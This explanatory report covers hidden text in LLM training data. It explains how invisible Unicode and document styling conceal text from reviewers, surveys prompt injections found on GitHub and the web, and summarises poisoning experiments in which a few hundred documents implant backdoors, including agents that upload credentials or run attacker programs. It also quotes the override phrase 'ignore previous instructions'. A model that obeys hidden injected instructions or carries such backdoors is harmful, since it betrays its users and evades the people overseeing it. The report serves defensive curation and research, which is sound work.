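# Screening training data for hidden text that human reviewers cannot see

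## What is hidden text in training data, and why can a model read what a reviewer cannot?

Hidden text in training data is text that is present in the data a language model receives but that a person viewing the same document normally does not see. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next, and much of that text comes from the public web. Web pages, PDFs and plain text files can all carry material that never shows on a screen, such as a comment in a page's source code, white type on a white background, or a character that has no visible shape. Much of this material is harmless, and some of it is necessary for displaying text properly. But the same means would let someone place content in front of a model without the dataset's curators noticing. (A curator is whoever collects, cleans and releases or uses a training dataset.)

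Suppose a museum's web page says "The museum opens at ten." Someone has added three invisible characters after "ten".

### From web page to plain text

A browser downloads a page as HTML, the markup language of the web, and renders it for display. A human reviewer sees only this rendered text. A crawler, the program that gathers pages for a dataset, stores what the server sent without rendering it. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, describes the three formats offered by Common Crawl, the non-profit archive behind many open datasets. WARC files preserve the raw HTML, WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted, and WAT files hold metadata.

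Models train on plain text, which has to be taken out of a web page's HTML in a step called text extraction. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools that curators use for this. One of them, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each as main content or boilerplate by its length, link density and share of very common words. Another, resiliparse, applies fast rules about tags and text patterns. Neither tool renders the page as a browser would, so at best it can infer from the markup what a person would see.

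The choice of extractor strongly affects which pages pass filtering. When Li and colleagues ran three extractors on the same crawl and applied the same filters, 61% of the pages that passed did so under only one of the three. A reviewer checking the text of a web page therefore needs to know which extractor produced it.

The next step is cleaning. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a typical order, which is to extract the text, filter it for language and quality, and then remove duplicates. A filter that scores whole pages would probably let the museum page pass, because the page is fluent English and three extra characters barely change it. Some pipelines also strip or replace individual characters, but we will assume for now that these three get through.

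### What the file holds

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software follows, assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, with the letters A to F standing for 10 to 15). Butler (2025) explains in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* that simple Latin text has one code point for each character on the screen. However, one Devanagari character can take two code points, and some code points produce no mark at all.

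The three characters after "ten" are invisible letters that spell "six". They belong to a Unicode block of "tag" characters, which contains invisible versions of the ordinary keyboard characters. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to the code point of an ordinary letter gives the code point of its invisible version.

| Position | Code point | Unicode name | On the screen | Stored bytes (UTF-8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
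| 1 | U+0074 | Latin small letter t | t | 74 |
| 2 | U+0065 | Latin small letter e | e | 65 |
| 3 | U+006E | Latin small letter n | n | 6E |
| 4 | U+E0073 | Tag Latin small letter s | nothing | F3 A0 81 B3 |
| 5 | U+E0069 | Tag Latin small letter i | nothing | F3 A0 81 A9 |
| 6 | U+E0078 | Tag Latin small letter x | nothing | F3 A0 81 B8 |

The reviewer sees only three of the six characters in the file. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, the visible word takes 3 bytes and the invisible one takes 12. An exact search of the file for "six" finds nothing, because the tag letters have different code points from ordinary letters.

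Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* shows a real file of this kind. In a browser it looks like a pair of empty square brackets. A short script that prints each character's number and name lists 14 code points, 12 of which are tag characters that spell the blog's name.

Software that shows nothing for such characters is working as intended. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* says that programs should render a class of characters it calls default ignorable as invisible and without width if they do not support them. The class includes the joiners that control how neighbouring letters connect in some scripts, the marks that set the direction of Arabic or Hebrew text, and the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break. Tag characters are also currently used in the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Because invisible characters can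 have legitimate uses like these, a curator cannot treat every one as an attack.

Whether text is invisible also depends on the program displaying it. Several Language Log readers opened the bracket file and saw accented letters and boxes. The file contained the same bytes for everyone, but their software had guessed the wrong encoding and displayed those bytes as Western European letters.

### From characters to tokens

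A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a sequence of bytes, and replaces each token with an identifying number. The model receives these numbers rather than the code points, and fonts, colours and screens do not affect them. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, stress that tokenization determines how the data is represented before the model has any contact with it.

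A widely used tokenizer design encodes every character, even one missing from its vocabulary. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Vocabularies built in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contain a token for each of the 256 possible values of a byte. If a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer splits it into its bytes, so every valid string has an encoding. An invisible "s" can become as many as four tokens (F3, A0, 81, B3), or fewer if the vocabulary has a token for a longer piece. *Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting web content from automated crawlers, likewise explains that invisible characters in general still become token numbers and change the model's input.

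These byte tokens occur in the data that models are trained on. Zhang and colleagues examined the numbers that four open models store for each token, which move away from their starting values when the token occurs in training. Among the byte tokens, only the numbers for the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 had stayed at their starting values. The numbers for the byte F3, which begins every tag character, had moved in all four models, although F3 never appeared as a separate token in the researchers' own 540-megabyte sample of public text. F3 also begins other rare characters, so this shows that the models were trained on the first byte of a tag character, but not necessarily on tag characters themselves.

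A model can receive hidden characters without understanding them. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to answer something else. The models followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of cases when they had no hint that hidden text was present and could not run code. When they could run code and were given decoding rules, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. "Read" here means that the characters are part of the input, where a model can use them or learn from them, though what it does with them has to be tested.

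### What training does with the tokens

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest training run, a model processes general text. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more likely. The software treats the tokens of the invisible "six" like any others, because no label marks them as invisible to people. The model learns to predict them and also uses them as context for predicting the tokens that follow.

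After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model with smaller training runs on selected material to shape how it behaves, for instance by showing it good answers to questions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats both stages as open to manipulation. Pretraining data comes from a huge range of websites, and fine-tuning data may come from many people the developer does not know.

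Hidden text is a worry when someone has designed it for a model to learn, since one stray "six" on one museum page would hardly change a model. Data poisoning is an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and a poisoned document is a training document that someone has written or altered to implant a behaviour in the model. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, a character sequence or a context. A good trigger is rare in normal use, since otherwise ordinary users would set off the behaviour by accident and notice it.

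A poisoned document can be simple. In an experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary training document, added the word SUDO in angle brackets as the trigger, and then added 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. In the experiment, 250 of these documents in the training data were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it.

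Both the trigger word and the gibberish were visible. Poisoning does not require hidden text, and most hidden text is unrelated to poisoning. An attacker might hide the trigger, the behaviour to be learned, or both, but we cannot tell from experiments with visible poison whether the hidden version would work as well.

### Instructions for a deployed model and text for training

Most public discussion of invisible characters concerns a different attack, prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into the material that a trained model is processing. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a blog post from January 2024, describes an early case. The engineer Riley Goodside had shown that pasting harmless-looking text into ChatGPT could make it generate an image, because the text contained instructions in tag characters. According to the post, web pages, PDFs and databases can also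 carry such instructions. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the instructions in a source that the model will consult.

This works because applications built on language models give the model instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the request and the page arrive as one stream of tokens, and the model can mistake a command in the page for one from the user.

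An injected instruction takes effect immediately, but only while the text is in the model's context. It doesn't change the model's weights, so later conversations without the text are unaffected. Application developers can also filter incoming text, and Embrace The Red recommends removing tag characters from both user input and model output.

Poisoning takes effect more slowly, because the text does nothing until a curator collects it and a developer trains on it, which may be months or years after its author put it online. After training, the effect is in the model and reaches everyone who uses it, including people who never visit the original page. Deleting the page then does not remove the effect. A filter on incoming text might still catch the trigger if somebody knows what it is.

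An invisible instruction that someone wrote for chatbots in 2024 may still be online when a crawler collects the page, and it then becomes training text whether or not its author intended that. Other hidden text is meant for training and can protect a document's owner. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) put invisible characters into documents so that a model would learn them, which lets the owner test later whether a developer used the documents for fine-tuning.

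### Why people cannot simply read the data

Software that displays invisible characters solves the problem for a single document. The Unicode Consortium mentions "Display Hidden" modes that reveal normally hidden characters, and the script that Language Log used does the same. A training dataset is too large for this to solve the problem, which would remain even if every character were visible.

Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, an earlier generation of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 900,000 working years to read that much. (The data covers 119 languages, so it could not be one person anyway.)

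Reading a random sample is unlikely to uncover a small number of poisoned documents. If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a team that reads 10,000 at random has about one chance in 400 of seeing any of them. The team would also have to recognise a poisoned document among the debris that web data contains by accident. In the program code that Zhang and colleagues sampled, 39% of the characters that the tokenizer had to split into bytes were stray control characters, typically left over from encoding mistakes. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a passage of gibberish is an attack or a broken file, or whether a fluent false statement is poison or an honest error. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that finding poisoned data within a large corpus "may be very difficult".

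A page may also change after a reviewer approves it and before a developer trains on it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy a domain on such a list and replace its contents. They propose that the publisher release a cryptographic hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, so that users can check their downloads against it. A matching hash proves only that the copy is the same as the publisher's, so it would not reveal an invisible "six" that was already in the publisher's copy.

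## How is text hidden, and how often is it found?

Someone can hide text by using characters that have no visible shape, the layout and styling of a document, or data that a server sends alongside a page. The choice matters to a data curator because text extraction removes styling but keeps most characters. White text on a white background therefore becomes readable in a dataset, while the museum's invisible "six" remains as hard to see as it was on the page.

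### Hiding in the characters

Zero-width characters take up no room in displayed text. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) lists four common ones: the zero-width space (U+200B), the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), the zero-width joiner (U+200D) and the zero-width no-break space (U+FEFF). A writer can hide a message by using two of them as 0 and 1 and spelling out each letter in binary. In Graves's tests, a 12-character instruction written with eight digits per character became 96 invisible characters. A program that shows code points would display such a message as a long run of only two code points.

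A single zero-width character is often harmless. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning text from scanned books. The pipeline deletes the zero-width space but keeps the zero-width joiner and non-joiner because Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts use them.

Any two invisible characters can encode a binary message. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* uses "invisible times" (U+2062) and "invisible plus" (U+2064), which are meant for mathematical notation. The letter A takes 24 bytes in this scheme instead of the usual one.

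Tag characters, which spelled "six" on the museum's page, are more compact because each one stands for a whole letter. According to Embrace The Red, they began as labels for the language of a text and were later used in emoji. Ordinary text rarely needs them except in flag emoji.

A variation selector is an invisible code point that follows a character and sets which version of it is displayed, such as a plain or coloured heart. Unicode has 256 of them, enough to represent every value of a byte, so a row of selectors can encode any file. One selector after an emoji is normal, but a long row of them after a single character probably holds data.

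Direction controls leave characters visible but hide their order. The right-to-left override (U+202E) makes the text after it run backwards on the screen, so a person reads the characters in a different order from the one stored in the file.

Private-use characters are code points that Unicode leaves free for anyone to assign, for instance to a company's logo. Software typically shows a blank when the font has no symbol for one, according to MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The entry cites the malware GlassWorm, which used private-use characters to keep its code from showing in programmers' editors.

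A complete list of invisible characters is hard to compile. Li and colleagues, who hide markers in documents to trace their use in fine-tuning, displayed 235 control and format code points in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. They kept 130 that had no visible effect, but warn that some could show up in other software. Their list also omits variation selectors and private-use characters, because Unicode puts those in other categories.

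Lookalike letters are a separate case because they disguise text without hiding it. The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) looks the same as the Latin "a" (U+0061) in most fonts, so a reader sees a familiar word while a search for its Latin spelling misses it. An editor that reveals invisible characters does not expose the substitution, because the Cyrillic letter is visible.

### Hiding in the document

A document's author can also use the document format to hide text written in ordinary letters. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper on a tool for finding hidden prompts, lists most of the methods below.

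| Method | What the file contains | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Text between comment marks in the page's source | Nothing, since browsers do not display comments |
| CSS hiding | A style rule that switches off the display of a passage | Nothing, or an empty gap |
| Matching colours | Text in the colour of its background | Blank space |
| Tiny text | A font size at or near zero | Nothing, or a thin line |
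| Off-page text | A position far outside the page or its visible area | Nothing |
| Covered text | An image or other object stacked on top of the text | The object |
| Clipping or transparency | A display window of zero area, or an opacity of zero | Nothing |
| PDF layer | A layer with its visibility switched off | Nothing |
| Undrawn PDF text | Letters with neither fill nor outline | Nothing, though a mouse can select the text |
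| Altered font | A font that assigns the wrong shapes to characters | Blanks, or different text |

Many of these methods have everyday uses. Web designers switch off the display of a menu until a visitor clicks on it, and undrawn text makes the PDF of a scanned book searchable. It is harder to find an innocent reason for altering a font. Murray made a font that displays every character as a blank. A font could also display one letter in place of another, so that the page shows a different sentence from the one in the file.

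Whether text hidden in a document reaches a dataset depends on the extraction tool. Murray reports that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignores PDF layers that are switched off and text outside the outermost page boundary. But ChatGPT could read both in August 2025.

A website's operator can also put text outside the displayed page. It can go in HTTP headers, which are short lines that a server sends before the page and that browsers do not show, or in the metadata that pages carry for search engines and link previews.

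### Counting hidden text on GitHub

The most detailed count comes from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes to code) and comments. These included every public issue and pull request that people and programs created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from an incomplete public archive that the researchers used from August 2025 onwards.

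Their detector extracted HTML comments and discarded the routine markers that automated tools leave. That left 4.9 million items (3.4%) with hidden text. Two language models then judged in turn whether the text was meant for an AI system, and 13,141 items passed both. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from templates that GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests, so the person who posted the item had not written it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items scanned.

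By these figures, about one in 2,150 items with hidden text was directed at AI, and most of those were harmless too. In 1,519 of these 2,281 items, a project was coordinating its own AI agents, for example with a hidden note that one agent had already claimed a task. Another 374 steered what an AI system would write, such as the language of a code review, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. The remaining 43 were attacks, most often attempts to steal passwords or access keys.

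The rate in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June to 15.4 in September, mainly because more projects were leaving notes for their own agents. When the researchers checked again on November 10, the hidden text of 34 of the 43 attacks was still online, where a crawler could collect it.

Nakibly and Babo also tested searching for suspicious phrases. They matched 3,721 phrases against one month of GitHub text and excluded output from AI review tools and anything written by a repository's owner. This left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false positives. Among these, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match a phrase, 29 reported or discussed a prompt injection attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects or removes such text.

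The detector looked for more ways of hiding text in READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects. Among the two million most popular repositories, 5.1% had hidden text in the README, and 107 had hidden text directed at AI. Of those 107, 105 used HTML comments, one used CSS and one used invisible Unicode. The Unicode case was a message in tag characters instructing AI systems to praise a particular contributor's work.

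Invisible Unicode appeared in only 1,777 of the two million READMEs. The researchers decoded every instance by hand, and almost all came from emoji, Persian and Arabic spelling, or copying and pasting. This is good evidence that invisible characters seldom carry messages in popular READMEs. It is weaker evidence about issues and comments, where the detector looked only for HTML comments. Anyone can post an issue, and outsiders may hide text in different ways from the maintainers who write a project's README.

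### Counting hidden text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches in a partly automated review and confirmed 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about 10 instructions per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo give the open-web rate as 13 per million, but that figure includes 3,312 more instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

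Of the 15,387 instructions from all three sources, the researchers classed 87% as not visible. About half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, and only 356 were in HTML comments, the main hiding place on GitHub. The difference is probably because someone posting on GitHub cannot set the server's headers and GitHub strips most styling.

Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026 and tested whether a person could see the instructions within the displayed part of each page. They found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible, while the others had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. The most common methods were giving the text low contrast with the background (2,397 cases), covering it with another element (1,860) and placing it outside the visible part of the window (1,802), often in combination.

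Some of these may have been faint rather than hidden. The test counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for normal text. Medium grey text on white can fall just below that and still be legible.

The rate of 10 per million is probably too high for training data in one respect, because at least 5,408 of the Common Crawl instructions were in HTTP headers, which are not part of the HTML that extraction tools process. Fewer than six per million could have entered a dataset by the usual route. The rate is probably too low in another respect, because a search for ordinary phrases cannot match a phrase spelled in tag characters or zero-width binary. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about invisible characters on the web. The researchers call their count a lower bound, since it also misses unfamiliar wording and other languages.

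Fifty-four templates covered 95% of the instructions. The most common, a command for the reader to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Google's threat intelligence researchers also scanned Common Crawl and reported their findings in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). They searched for known phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. As on GitHub, most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection. Most of the rest were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts at promotion and efforts to turn AI systems away. The few malicious examples were unsophisticated.

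Google reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but published no totals, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Rates can be much higher where an author has something to gain from an AI reader. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of job applications that found hidden instructions in about 1% of real résumés. Some academic papers have also contained hidden instructions, though this seems rarer. Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and it flagged three, all false alarms. The tool looks for phrases similar to a short list of known prompts, so it would have missed hidden text on other subjects.

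### Whether models decode what they receive

Text hidden by styling needs no decoding because programs that process the file read it as ordinary text. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing instructions hidden this way. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of cases when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received the HTML. The researchers suggest that the markup contains signs that the text was hidden, and that converting the page to plain text removes them. Training datasets usually store pages as plain text, although summarising a page is a different process from training on it.

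Invisible characters are harder for a model to use. Graves tested this with trivia questions, encoding instructions in either zero-width binary or tag characters, and collected 8,308 answers. The models almost never followed an invisible instruction when they had neither code nor hints about the encoding. With code but no hints, they followed it in 0 to 11% of cases. They followed it at rates near 100% only when they had both.

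The results also differed by developer. With code and hints, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 followed all of the instructions in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves attributes this to differences in tokenizers and training data. Alternatively, a filter may have removed the tag characters before they reached the OpenAI model, since Embrace The Red mentions that a few vendors had already made fixes at that point in their systems.

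Embrace The Red also reports that many models treat tag characters directly as instructions, but Graves measured near-zero rates without hints. The two may have tested different models or situations. Newer models have since replaced all five that Graves tested, and Embrace The Red expects decoding to become more reliable as models improve, so the low rates may be out of date.

### How much hidden text is aimed at training

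These surveys counted text aimed at deployed systems and found it by looking for instructions, but a poisoned document need not contain any. The documents in Anthropic's experiment consisted of ordinary text, a trigger word and random tokens, so a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would have missed all of them. The amount of hidden text placed on the web to influence training is therefore unknown.

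The two audiences overlap somewhat. The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, and some explicitly forbid the text's use for training. The people who wrote them were mostly trying to keep content out of a model or spoil a scraper's output, and the study reports no sign that they wanted to implant a backdoor.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the open training dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. The web surveys thus describe the raw material of these datasets before cleaning. Graf and colleagues also estimate that about 0.13% of crawled pages would let an attacker get text into a training dataset by posting visible comments. They do not show that anyone has done so.

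We know of one case in which developers deliberately put poisoned documents into a real pretraining dataset, though the text was not hidden. The developers of the open model Apertus added 50 synthetic conversations, each twice, to study whether the behaviours the conversations taught would survive later training. *Apertus* (2025) explains that the developers chose harmless behaviours and published the conversations.

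A brief search of the literature found no survey that counts hidden text in released training datasets, which would be the best way to measure the problem. The closest match, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), concerns images. It describes a scan of CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images, that found backdoors nobody appears to have planted. It also reports that popular open models had already been trained on web data containing them.

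## How few poisoned documents are enough to change a model?

Until late 2025, researchers usually measured a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed a share of 0.1%. At that share, three of its four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. The simplest attack, which made a model produce gibberish, needed only 0.001%. However, the models had received just 5% of a full pretraining run.

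If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In a later experiment, however, 250 poisoned documents were enough to change a model trained on a dataset of that size.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

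*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the full account of the experiment with the SUDO trigger. The researchers kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after earlier research on making the best use of a given amount of computing. The largest model's dataset therefore had 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest model's. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

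The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They used eight combinations of model and dataset and trained each one three times per amount of poison, with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

To test a model, they gave it 300 openings of ordinary documents, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and let it continue the text. They then calculated the perplexity of each continuation, a measure of how unpredictable the model found its tokens. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens the probability p_i, then

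perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i)

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training, 250 documents had raised perplexity after the trigger by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest, according to Anthropic's published charts.

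The poisoned share follows from the average length of a poisoned document, which was 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

(The average is higher than the documents' recipe suggests. The researchers drew the gibberish from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer, and the models' own tokenizer probably split it into more pieces.) For the smallest model, with 12 billion tokens of training data, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The attack worked in both cases, although the share differed by a factor of more than 20. Adding clean text therefore does not weaken the attack, and a curator's filter would have to catch most of a very small number of documents.

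In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor began to take hold in the 7B and 13B models after they had seen about 100 to 125 of them, when perplexity after the trigger started to climb. The 600M model needed roughly 150 to 250, whether it trained on half, the usual or double the usual amount of text. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents may have ended just before the backdoor would have taken hold. The minimum for this attack is somewhere between 100 and 250, but the researchers tested no number in between.

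The experiment also did not vary document length, so the number of documents may partly reflect the amount of poisoned text. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

This is strong evidence about a narrow case. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to implant others, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. The team measured the backdoor after pretraining, before any fine-tuning. The poisoned text was also fully visible. Qwen3 was reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 140 times as many as the 13B model. In that dataset, 250 poisoned documents would make up one token in 86 million, and we know of no experiment testing whether they would still be enough.

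### Other behaviours need other numbers

Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after three Latin words. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

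Training software processes documents in batches and adjusts the model after each batch. The share of poisoned documents in a batch made some difference. When it was large, the model needed more poisoned documents in total. The researchers suspect that a model has to be adjusted on poisoned documents a certain number of times to learn the behaviour.

A further test used batches of 1,024 documents, all of them poisoned. The attack worked well after four such batches, or about 4,000 documents, whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training. So the amount of earlier clean text did not matter, but the number of poisoned documents was far higher than 250.

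The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

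The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, an attacker facing a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data similarly well. Training settings had a much larger effect than dataset size. The learning rate sets how strongly each batch changes the model, and raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

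Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SilentCall* with a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands. The poisoned examples trained it to also upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. Across 161 runs, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a run as successful if the agent uploaded credentials in at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and four runs with the same amounts of data had upload rates between 23% and 99.7%. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples,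 so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in the Llama experiment.

A much smaller number can be enough in other settings. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 paper on adapters (small add-ons that developers train while the main model stays fixed), reports a success rate above 90% with 23 poisoned examples. The number needed therefore varies widely with the behaviour and the training method, even though it stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows.

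The effect of model size is less settled. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested fine-tuning attacks on 24 models with 1.5B to 72B parameters and, according to Souly and colleagues, concluded that larger models are more susceptible. But *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern in models from 1B to 70B. A backdoor that made models misclassify text had a success rate at or near 100% in the 1B and 4B models and was strong at 70B, but its success rate was only 2 to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was the most susceptible to a different backdoor, which switched off refusals.

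### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language switch slowly became less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, though they tested too few mixtures to explain why. In the Llama experiment, placing all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and following it with 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

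The researchers also simulated the training that teaches a model to behave safely, using German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour because they taught the models not to answer in German. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted might not include such examples.

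Results from other fine-tuning studies conflict on whether later training disables a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), renewed safety training did not weaken a backdoor in a 1B Llama model, whose success rate was 84% before and 86% after. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the model family and on how much safety training the model had already received.

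Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The later training used only clean data, in three stages: example conversations, preference training, and practice on tasks that software can check. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls.

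The researchers compared two triggers. The rare one was a row of ten unusual but visible full stops, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The ordinary one was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company. Most of the poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a changelog or a forum answer. The table gives the success rates after all later training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

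| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later training hardly weakened the backdoor. In the 4B model with the ordinary trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The rate depended heavily on the form of the poison, and was only 3.2% in the same model when the documents showed the behaviour in sample conversations.

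These rates favor the attacker because the researchers let the agent try each task 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. An attack that works on only about 8% of single attempts could score 92.7% on this measure. The researchers argue that the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times.

The attack also used far more than 250 documents. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 short documents. When the researchers reduced this to 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the attack's success rate in the 4B model fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, based on one run at each level. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that made every model in the earlier experiment produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in the behaviour they tried to produce, the training that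 followed and how they measured success, so we cannot tell which difference explains the gap. We also don't know how well the ordinary trigger, which was much more effective, would work with so few poisoned documents.

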